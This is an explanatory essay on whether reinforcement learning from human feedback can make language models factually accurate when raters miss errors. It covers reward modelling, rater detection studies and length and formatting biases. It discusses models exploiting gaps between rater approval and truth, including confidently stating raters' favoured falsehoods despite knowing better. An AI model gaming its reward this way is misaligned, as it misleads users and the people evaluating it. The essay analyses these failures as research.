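# Can reinforcement learning from human feedback make language models factually accurate when human raters are unreliable?

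## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what would factual alignment require of it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict those choices, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. The method grew out of work on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and became widely known with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. It is still one of several stages in training chat assistants. Factual alignment has a narrower aim, which is to make a model's statements true and its expressed confidence match how often it is right. RLHF can serve that aim only to the extent that people choose the more accurate answers.

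When asked what percentage of their brain people typically use, OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered 10%. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) quotes this old misconception among its examples of falsehoods picked up from human text. Suppose a model gives two answers to the same question, and a rater in a hurry picks the more polished one. The rejected answer reads, "All of it. The 10% figure is a myth." The chosen answer takes three friendly paragraphs, puts the figure at 10%, credits unnamed neuroscientists and ends with tips for unlocking the rest.

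### From one choice to a trained model

Developers first need a model that answers questions, so that people can compare its answers. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word in vast quantities of text, and after pretraining alone, a model may respond to a question about the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written to sample prompts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the model that set the standard recipe. Recipes have since grown to around a million prompts, with other models writing most of the answers, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human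 Feedback* (2026).

Imitation can already make a model somewhat less accurate. If a demonstration contains a fact that the model didn't learn in pretraining, imitating it trains the model to make claims it has no basis for. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) proposes training only on examples whose every claim the model learned in pretraining.

Then come the preference comparisons, each a rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, over 33,000 prompts, so that one ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a score, or reward, $r$, and makes the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depend on the difference alone:

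$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of $r_A - r_B$. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If three in four raters choose the polished answer about the brain, its fitted reward is $\ln 3$ (about 1.1) higher than the other answer's, regardless of why they chose it.

Nobody can rate every answer a model might write, so the developer trains a reward model to predict the scores. This is a language model with its final layer changed to output a single number, and training minimises

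$$-\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

over all comparisons, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function again. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. What matters for facts is how the reward model generalises. It has to tie the raters' choice to something in the text, and here the candidates include the friendly tone, the length, the neuroscientists and the 10% figure itself. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's weaknesses, put the difficulty this way: the training signal is human approval, where one would want a ground-truth rating, and a model can exploit any gap between the two.

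In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers call it the policy, written $\pi$, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers. The policy writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this would drag the policy into strange text that happens to score well, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

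$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. A small $\beta$ makes moving cheap and so means more optimisation pressure. The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

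$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the ideal result of RLHF is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

For the brain question, suppose the starting model gives the plain, true answer 60% of the time and the polished, false one 40%, and the reward model has learned the reward difference of $\ln 3$ exactly. With $\beta = 1$, training triples the odds of the polished answer, so it appears 67% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds grow ninefold and the share is 86%. With $\beta = 0.25$, the share is 98%, although only three raters in four preferred that answer. If the same majority had preferred the true answer, training at $\beta = 0.5$ would have raised its share from 60% to 93%. Real training only approximates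 this solution, and real models have far more than two answers to choose from, but the direction of the effect is the same.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It inverts the exact solution, which gives the best policy for a set of rewards, to express an answer's reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability at the start of training. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The rater's choice of the polished answer enters this loss just as it would have entered the reward model's.

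Developers now usually add another stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as the answer to a math problem. Lambert describes the preference stage, by contrast, as mostly about style and qualities that are hard to quantify. When a rater chooses between prose answers about the brain, that one choice covers both their style and their facts.

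### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

Factual accuracy is the extent to which a model's checkable statements are true. Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it states only what is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system can still be wrong. A model that learned from its training text that people use only 10% of their brains, and repeats this myth, is honest but inaccurate. A model that knows the right answer but gives the myth because raters liked it is both inaccurate and dishonest. The user sees the same sentence in both cases, but the first error comes from a lack of knowledge and the second from the wrong reward.

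Telling these cases apart requires finding out what a model believes, and it isn't obvious that this is possible. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. The test then applies pressure, and counts the model as honest if its statement under pressure matches its belief, and as accurate if its belief matches the facts. Even without pressure, a model may have the relevant knowledge but fail to state it, which researchers call a "know-tell gap". *FAITH* (2026), a training method for factual alignment, starts from the observation that such a model may answer a question wrongly on one attempt and correctly on another.

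Evans and colleagues argue against relying on honesty alone as a training target, even though it may seem fairer than penalising a model for what it could not know. If training rewards some false statements and also enforces honesty, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehoods.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Suppose two models each get 60 out of 100 questions right, but one always claims certainty while the other says it is about 60% sure. They are equally accurate, but only the second gives its users a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. Preference training can worsen calibration even when accuracy doesn't change, because it concentrates probability on fewer answers, as in the move from 40% to 98% above. *The Alignment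 Paradox* (2026) describes this in models trained with preference optimisation, which went from harmless uncertainty on factual questions to confident error.

A model can also score well on truthfulness and honesty by giving no answers. Factual alignment therefore requires answers that are useful as well as true, and abstention (declining to answer, or responding "I don't know") only where the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

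### Two senses of "ground"

The claim that human feedback grounds factual accuracy might mean that training on it makes models more accurate in practice, or it might mean, more strongly, that the information about what is true comes from the feedback. Evans and colleagues mean the stronger claim when they write that imitation of human text and reinforcement learning from human feedback both depend on humans "as the source of ground truth".

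Feedback could make a model more accurate in practice without being the source of the facts. In the exact solution above, training multiplies the probabilities of answers that the starting model can already give, and an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. If the plain answer about the brain becomes more likely, pretraining had already given it some probability.

The rankings also seem to contain too little information to be the source of a model's knowledge of geography or medicine. A ranking of nine answers contains at most about 18.5 bits. Even if a labeller had ranked nine answers to every one of InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts, the rankings together would have contained at most about 76 kilobytes, roughly the size of a long essay. The written demonstrations contained more information.

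Lambert calls this the elicitation view, in which training after pretraining draws out and strengthens what the base model already has. Lambert also thinks the view is coming to hold only for lighter training recipes, because leading developers now spend far more computation on reinforcement learning than they used to. But most of the added computation has gone to tasks with checkable results, so the elicitation view seems more likely to hold for training on preference comparisons than for training as a whole.

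*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, using a method that leaves people out of the labelling. Its algorithm searches for a set of true/false labels that are mutually predictable, meaning that the pretrained model can predict each label well from all the others. It also penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one question as both true. The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises them one at a time. One test used TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions that includes the brain example. Llama 3 70B sorted right answers from wrong ones about as well when trained on its own labels as when trained on the benchmark's correct labels. The smaller 8B model did somewhat worse with its own labels than with the correct ones. TruthfulQA had been public since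 2021, so some of it may have been in the pretraining text, and sorting answers is easier than writing them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people must supply the correct label for every answer.

In one test, human labels were less accurate than what the model could already produce without them. The task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the unsupervised method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels.

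The model cannot work out alone which of its concepts people want it to use. Wen and colleagues showed this with a deliberately unfair task, in which the better of two poems was whichever one mentioned the sun. The algorithm did no better than chance because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun, so only a person with that preference could have supplied the information.

Truth is a much more natural concept than a liking for sun poems, but other features of the data can stand out more. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of elicitation methods on such data, including a method related to Wen's that needs less compute. One dataset held political statements, each labeled for factual correctness and, separately, for political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements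 by leaning when the goal was to sort them by correctness. No method was reliable on any of the three kinds of difficulty the researchers built, and combining methods helped only partly.

Human feedback therefore has a narrower role than supplying the facts, but a necessary one. It has to distinguish true answers from answers that merely match popular belief, sound like a confident expert, or tell the user what they hope to hear. A modest amount of feedback might be enough. But feedback that can't make this distinction will reinforce one of those other qualities instead, and the model will keep repeating the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, even if it has learned the correct figure.

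### The condition in *Truthful AI*

Evans and colleagues write that a system trained on human feedback may learn to be truthful if that feedback "reliably penalises falsehoods". They add that if raters reward some falsehoods, the system will probably produce some.

Factual alignment does not require raters to be right every time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if 51 raters in 100 choose the true answer about the brain, the fitted reward for that answer is still higher, though only by about 0.04, and enough optimisation will make the model more likely to give it than the false one. Alignment fails when most raters prefer the false answer, or when they choose the true answer for some other quality and the reward model learns to reward that quality. In either case, more optimisation makes the problem worse.

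A comparison also penalises a falsehood only if the other answer is better. Lambert's *Preference Data* points out that the chosen answer in a preference dataset is often just the better of those available, not a correct one. If both answers about the brain give the 10% figure, the rater has to reward one of them.

What raters are told to look for also matters. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to consider truthfulness, but to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data and truthfulness only in the final evaluation. Their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is respectable for this kind of work. That agreement isn't evidence that the condition held, because raters who all believed the 10% myth would agree on that question every time.

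Evans and colleagues suggest having people evaluate statements carefully against clear criteria, such as scientific accuracy, rather than give quick overall impressions. They note that this could fail because a rater may mark a false statement as true, either out of malice or, more commonly, because the statement is complex and hard to check.

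## How often do human raters notice that an answer is false?

People who check a single sentence with web access reach the right verdict about three-quarters of the time. They do much worse when they look through a whole answer for a list of possible faults, and in one study they seem to have missed about four in five factual errors. The implications of either figure for RLHF depend on how closely the test resembles ordinary preference labelling, where raters compare whole answers and checking facts is at most one of several tasks.

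### Checking one sentence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. The researchers recruited 475 raters through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Raters had to complete a tutorial and pass a quiz, and could then research every sentence online. The researchers treated the majority verdict of three other people, specially trained in fact-checking, as the correct answer. Individual raters matched it 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several raters matched it 80.6% of the time.

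The average covers true sentences as well as false ones, so it is not the share of falsehoods that raters caught. For example, if four in five sentences were true, a rater who approved everything would score 80% without catching a single error. Raters could also lose marks for being cautious. The study counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as judgments that a sentence was inaccurate and scored "can't confidently assess" as a mistake, so a rater who reported finding no source for a true sentence got it wrong.

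Answers usually run to several sentences, which makes them harder to judge. If a rater has a 75.1% chance of judging each sentence correctly, independently of the others, the chance of judging every sentence correctly in a short, five-sentence answer is only 24%.

### Finding an error in a whole answer

Someone comparing two answers only needs to notice an error in one that the other lacks. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a test of this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write two answers of roughly five or eight sentences to each of 100 factual prompts. They then planted one to three errors by hand in one answer of each pair, changing names, numbers or dates but not the style, and corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa,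 one answer gives the tower nine storeys and the other eight.

Three annotators without special expertise then compared the answers. They declared a tie in 18% of cases, and otherwise agreed with the known answer 76.83% of the time. That agreement overstates how often they noticed the error, since someone who notices nothing and guesses will still be right half the time. If a share $s$ of the untied choices came from annotators who had noticed an error, and the rest were coin flips, then

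$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.768$$

which makes $s$ about 0.54. If every tie also counts as a missed error, the share falls to about 44% of all annotations. The estimate is rough, because an annotator who misses the error may favour the better-written answer instead of guessing. For training a reward model, the raw split may matter more: the annotators preferred the sound answer in about 63% of all cases and the corrupted one in about 19%.

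The planted errors give this test a more reliable standard of truth than most, although either answer may still contain some of GPT-4o mini's own mistakes. It isn't clear whether errors planted by hand are easier or harder to spot than models' own errors.

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports the lowest detection rates. The researchers suspected that a confident tone makes false statements easier to believe. They used five models, with between 6 and 52 billion parameters, to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers assertive, some cautious, some simply worded and some complex. Crowdworkers from Prolific, who were asked to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, marked whether each answer contained a factual error, among other faults. The researchers then carefully annotated 300 of the examples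 themselves.

| Hidden instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if every error that the crowdworkers marked was real, they found only about a fifth of the faulty answers when the model had no hidden instruction. For assertive answers they found less than a tenth, and for cautious ones a little over half. The crowdworkers thus had the ranking backwards: they marked the cautious answers as false most often, while the researchers found the fewest errors there. Hosking and colleagues think that the cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer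 claims. (The table leaves out answers in which the model refused, which the cautious instruction made much more common.)

The size of these gaps is uncertain for two reasons. First, the study used the most common verdict among several crowdworkers for each answer, so the others could outvote a single worker who had found an error. Second, the experts had themselves proposed the hypothesis. They could hardly avoid noticing which answers sounded assertive, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. They may also have counted minor errors that a crowdworker would excuse.

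Later work with other checkers supports the same conclusion, though. *DeFacto* is a dataset of summaries in which people had marked and explained factual inconsistencies with the source text. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a recheck in which a language model proposed possible errors and expert annotators accepted or rejected them. The recheck found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that the dataset labelled as consistent. The experts were again the researchers, but they had no stake in showing that tone misleads people. In some cases even they could not decide whether a proposed error was real.

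In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical experts and fact-checkers working from evidence adjudicate possible errors in chatbots' medical answers. The adjudicators confirmed many errors that the first annotators had missed. A language model judge helped find these errors but missed some that the annotators had caught.

### Marking errors that aren't there

Raters also mistake true statements for false ones, which can penalise a true answer. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers mark errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from structured data. Conditions were favourable, since only 50 of the 230 people who took a qualifying test passed, and the 45 who went on to the main task could see the source data.

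The researchers then reviewed 108 of the workers' marks. They judged 49 correct, 4 partly correct and 17 in the wrong category. They rejected 31 (about 29%) as wrong and could not decide about 7. Not all of the marks concerned facts, because the workers also looked for repetition and awkward phrasing. If the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues marked errors that weren't there at a similar rate, they caught even fewer real errors than the table above suggests.

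Kasner and colleagues also measured their own agreement. Seven of them annotated the same 12 texts, and their marks overlapped only moderately, averaging 0.444 on a scale where 1 means identical marks. So some of the apparent rater error in these studies is probably disagreement about what counts as an error or where in a sentence it lies.

### Why raters miss errors

Checking an answer takes time, and raters don't spend much on each one. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports a logged time of 419 seconds per pair for simple preference comparisons of long answers to deliberately difficult prompts. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for overall scores on a pair of answers and £0.60 for an error check on a pair. Median earnings were more than £13 an hour, which implies median times below 83 and 166 seconds respectively.

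| Study | Task | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Give each of two answers an overall score | Under 83 seconds |
| Hosking and colleagues | Check two answers for a list of errors | Under 166 seconds |
| Kasner and colleagues | Mark errors in a text of about 118 words, with the source data shown | 129 seconds |
| Jain and colleagues | Check one sentence, with web search | About 143 seconds |
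| *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | Choose between two long answers | 419 seconds |

Google DeepMind's raters spent almost as long on one sentence as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers could spend on two whole answers. At 143 seconds a sentence, checking two five-sentence answers would take about 24 minutes. Even the 419-second comparisons lasted less than a third of that time.

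Paying raters by the item makes this worse, because every extra minute of research lowers their hourly wage. A crowdworker paid £0.60 per pair who spent 24 minutes on one would earn about £1.50 an hour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union on people who do such work in the United States, lists low wages, time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among their working conditions.

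Paying raters for accuracy did little to improve it when Jain and colleagues tried it. They offered a new group of raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate for reaching 80% accuracy on sentences that an AI fact-checker had been unsure about. Accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus may have helped on the hardest items, where the AI fact-checker was wrong. Accuracy on those rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but this result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance and was one of several comparisons. These raters already earned an hourly wage and had been told to put quality before quantity, so a bonus might do more for raters who lose money by being careful.

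Practice appears to help more than money. When Jain and colleagues drew again from the same pool of raters after its members had done more fact-checking, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. It's unclear how much of this gain came from skill, because the unassisted raters may also have taken longer. Raters averaged 13 sentences an hour in the later round, down from 25 in the first, but three of the later round's four experiments gave them AI assistance, which slows people down.

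Raters who know the subject can still miss errors, although their knowledge should help too, particularly with errors that sound right to everyone else. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten experts evaluated a model's answers to scholarly questions. Without prompting, only one to three of them mentioned any given type of fabricated content. They mostly missed even made-up citation details, and one expert caught some only because the model had got the expert's own name wrong. When the experts worked through a list of specific error types, five identified false citation information. Ten people are too few for a reliable rate, and some may have noticed errors that they did not think worth mentioning. Even so, the experts already had the relevant knowledge, and working through the list led them to use it.

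Many facts lie outside any rater's knowledge, so detecting errors about them depends on search. In the *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) experiment, participants detected more of a model's false statements when they saw web search results alongside its output. The paper suggests that the extra reading may have burdened participants, and notes that they had no personal motive to find the right answer. A rater with many comparisons to finish may have even less reason to search.

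Lack of search cannot fully explain why raters miss errors, however. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers also looked for answers that misrepresented the prompt, such as a summary that changed what the news article had said. They only had to compare two texts on the same screen to find these errors, but they marked 5.0% of the ordinary answers, while the researchers marked 15.2%. For assertive answers, the crowdworkers marked 2.6% and the researchers 19.3%.

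First impressions seem to explain part of the rest. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked these answers down for relevance, but they also rated them less factual, even though their instructions told them to judge facts independently of the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form an early opinion of the whole answer, which then affects how they judge each kind of error. If so, raters would also give a polished answer credit for accuracy they hadn't checked.

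### When raters are not asked to check

The raters in most of these tests knew they were looking for errors. Jain and colleagues gave their raters the most help. They singled out one sentence, provided a tutorial on judging it, and asked only whether it was true. InstructGPT's labellers instead ranked several whole answers at a time and put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness. So 75% accuracy on single sentences probably overstates how well ordinary preference labels reflect the facts.

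Comparing two answers has one advantage over checking a sentence alone, because when the answers contradict each other, as the ones with eight and nine storeys do, the rater can see which fact to look up. This doesn't help when both answers contain the same error or only one mentions the point. The rater must also read closely enough to notice the contradiction and care which answer is right.

Another part of Hosking and colleagues' study shows that overall scores only weakly reflect errors when raters choose their own criteria. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 texts, most of them written by four language models and the rest reference texts from the datasets. The types included factual errors, misrepresentation of the prompt, refusals, repetition, irrelevance and bad formatting. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought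 important. A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten types contributed to the score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentation of the prompt lowered it far less.

A low weight could mean that people don't mind factual errors or that they don't notice them, and the design can't fully separate the two. The regression used the errors that the first group had marked. If crowdworkers miss most factual errors, many of the answers counted as accurate contained errors, and the estimated penalty would be too small. The crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about any other type. Their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, on a measure that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when everyone agrees. Refusals are easy to see, but two raters may well disagree about a fact if only one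 of them has looked it up.

Other evidence suggests that people mind errors once they know about them. In *Catch Me if You Search*, participants who learned that the model's output was inaccurate rated the system lower. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports on a more unusual task, in which people read explanations of a software agent's behavior. False content had no significant effect on their preferences in general, and the paper concludes that participants were unable to detect it. The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The estimated odds of perceiving a false statement were 1.6 times as high when one was present, but the margin of error runs from about 0.25 to 10 times, so participants may have been quite good at detecting false statements or unable to detect them.

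Asking people to look for errors may change what they reward. The crowdworkers who marked errors for Hosking and colleagues also gave overall scores, and for almost every type of error these scores were more closely related to the marks than the other group's scores were. The researchers attribute this to priming, meaning that people who have just checked for particular faults give those faults more weight. Some of the difference would appear anyway, because the same person supplied both the marks and the score. But if priming is even part of the cause, a developer could make preference labels somewhat more sensitive to factual errors by changing the form that raters fill in, though only to the errors that raters find.

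Without such a prompt, visible features of the text can influence the score more. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment with hidden instructions, different groups of crowdworkers rated assertiveness and overall quality, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. The researchers could not tell whether assertive wording raised the quality scores or whether better answers sounded more assertive.

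*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a small test that is closer to ordinary labelling. Annotators saw two final answers to the same question, along with background material, and were asked only which was better. They called the answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, their choice matched a language model's scoring of correctness 41 times, or 72% (margin of error 59% to 82%). The model's scores may be wrong, and some of the tied pairs may really have been equal in quality. If the scores are right, annotators preferred the more correct answer in 43% of all comparisons, even with the background material.

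## What do raters reward when they do not check the facts?

Length is the strongest visible cue in most of the data on human preferences. Lists, headings and bold type sway people only slightly, but they have a large effect on some reward models. People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them and answers that cite sources, whether or not the sources support the claims. The crowdworkers' ratings in the previous section suggest that confident wording is another cue. Raters may still care about the truth, since someone can like a tidy answer and still reject a false one. Only a few experiments have varied accuracy and presentation separately, and they suggest that raters' preferences depend largely on whether they notice the error.

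### Length

Much of the public evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry model, with one score for each AI model. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran the site added the style of the answers to the formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\right)$$

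Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' scores. Each $z$ is a normalised difference between the two answers, in length or in the number of lists, headers or bold passages, and each $\gamma$ measures how strongly that difference sways the vote. The most recent coefficients appear to be from April 2025, in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added differences in emojis and tone.

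| Feature of the answer | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | not included | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | not included | 0.029 |
| Negative tone | not included | −0.043 |

If $z$ is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time when the models are otherwise equal. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins less than 51% of the time. Effects this small can still change a leaderboard's rankings when many models have similar scores. When LMSYS controlled for style in 2024, the top model stayed first, but GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

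LMSYS acknowledges that these coefficients don't isolate the effect of length. A model's score reflects its average quality, but a particular answer may be longer because the model had more to say on that question. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Some of the apparent preference for length could therefore be a preference for quality.

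The preference for longer answers also depends on what people ask for. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes in the same kind of contest between models that search the web. The coefficient for length was 0.334 across all questions but 0.156 when users wanted to look up a fact.

Model judges seem to favor long answers more than people do. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model chooses between answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimated what the judge would have chosen if the answers had been equally long. This adjustment raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and the human ranking on Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

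A reward model can also turn a mild human preference for length into a strong one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used comparisons from WebGPT, an OpenAI project in which people judged long answers to questions. The raters had chosen the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs. But when a reward model trained on these choices scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. In most comparisons, the reward model gave the two answers similar scores. Where the scores differed clearly, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when the rater had chosen the shorter one.

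Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the average answer length from 100 tokens (words or word fragments) to 230. Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, and found that improvements at a given length accounted for only 2% of the gain in reward. The share was 53% for technical questions where upvotes had supplied the labels, so length doesn't always account for most of the gain.

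Another experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting model's answers beat the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and may themselves favour longer answers.

The winning answers averaged 118 tokens, only slightly longer than before. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and no improvement. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented repetitive padding and led the model to write more descriptive answers. So rewarding length can apparently improve answers in ways other than making them longer, at least according to model judges.

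### Lists, bold type and emojis

Much of raters' apparent preference for lists is a preference for longer answers. When LMSYS included length in its regression, the coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031, and the coefficient for bold type fell from 0.056 to 0.019.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied formatting in more detail. It first counted seven features in the preferred and rejected answers of several datasets: length, bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative phrases such as "Sure". One dataset held about 50,000 votes by Arena users, and another held GPT-4's choices on AlpacaEval.

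| Share of answers with the feature | Arena users: preferred | Arena users: rejected | GPT-4: preferred | GPT-4: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Affirmative phrases | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Links | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Emojis | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

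Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favor long answers, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, but that only GPT-4 favors emojis and links. The counts are weak evidence for these preferences because they don't control for length or quality, and because people and GPT-4 judged different answers. However, Arena's regression also gives emojis a coefficient close to zero, which supports the finding that people don't favor them.

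Zhang and colleagues ran a much better controlled test on model judges by removing a feature from answers that contained it, which gave 200 otherwise identical pairs per feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type in 80% of pairs and the plain version in 1%, and called the other 19% ties. It never chose the version without emojis. Five of the six open models they tested also favoured bold type, with win rates between 77.5% and 99%.

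Among the open models, the win rate for answers with emojis ranged from 15% to 97%. The model at 15% was trained on a dataset in which emojis were slightly more common in rejected answers than in preferred ones, which may explain its low rate. No people judged these pairs, so the evidence with content held fixed applies only to models.

Zhang and colleagues next asked how much biased data it takes to give a reward model a preference for formatted answers. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and deleted every example containing bold type or lists. They then added pairs in which the formatted version of an answer was labelled as better than the plain one.

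| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Win rate of bold version | Win rate of list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The starting dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500. The experiment probably makes the reward model look more fragile than it would be in practice, because Zhang and colleagues had removed all other evidence about formatting, and only formatting could explain the labels in the added pairs. In ordinary data, some formatted answers lose, and many other differences between answers could explain the label. Still, a developer who collects a million comparisons could easily have several thousand in which formatting decided the label.

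The bias then carried over to the selected answers. In best-of-n selection, a model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With a reward model biased towards bold type and lists, raising $n$ from 1 to 256 increased the share of selected answers with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Training had a larger effect, particularly when the reward model scored new answers as training continued. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary DPO, which uses one batch of comparisons, with iterative DPO, which collects new comparisons from the updated model in each of three rounds. Both methods used the biased reward model and the same number of prompts.

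| Model | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists | Score on GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9% |
| After ordinary DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| After iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% |

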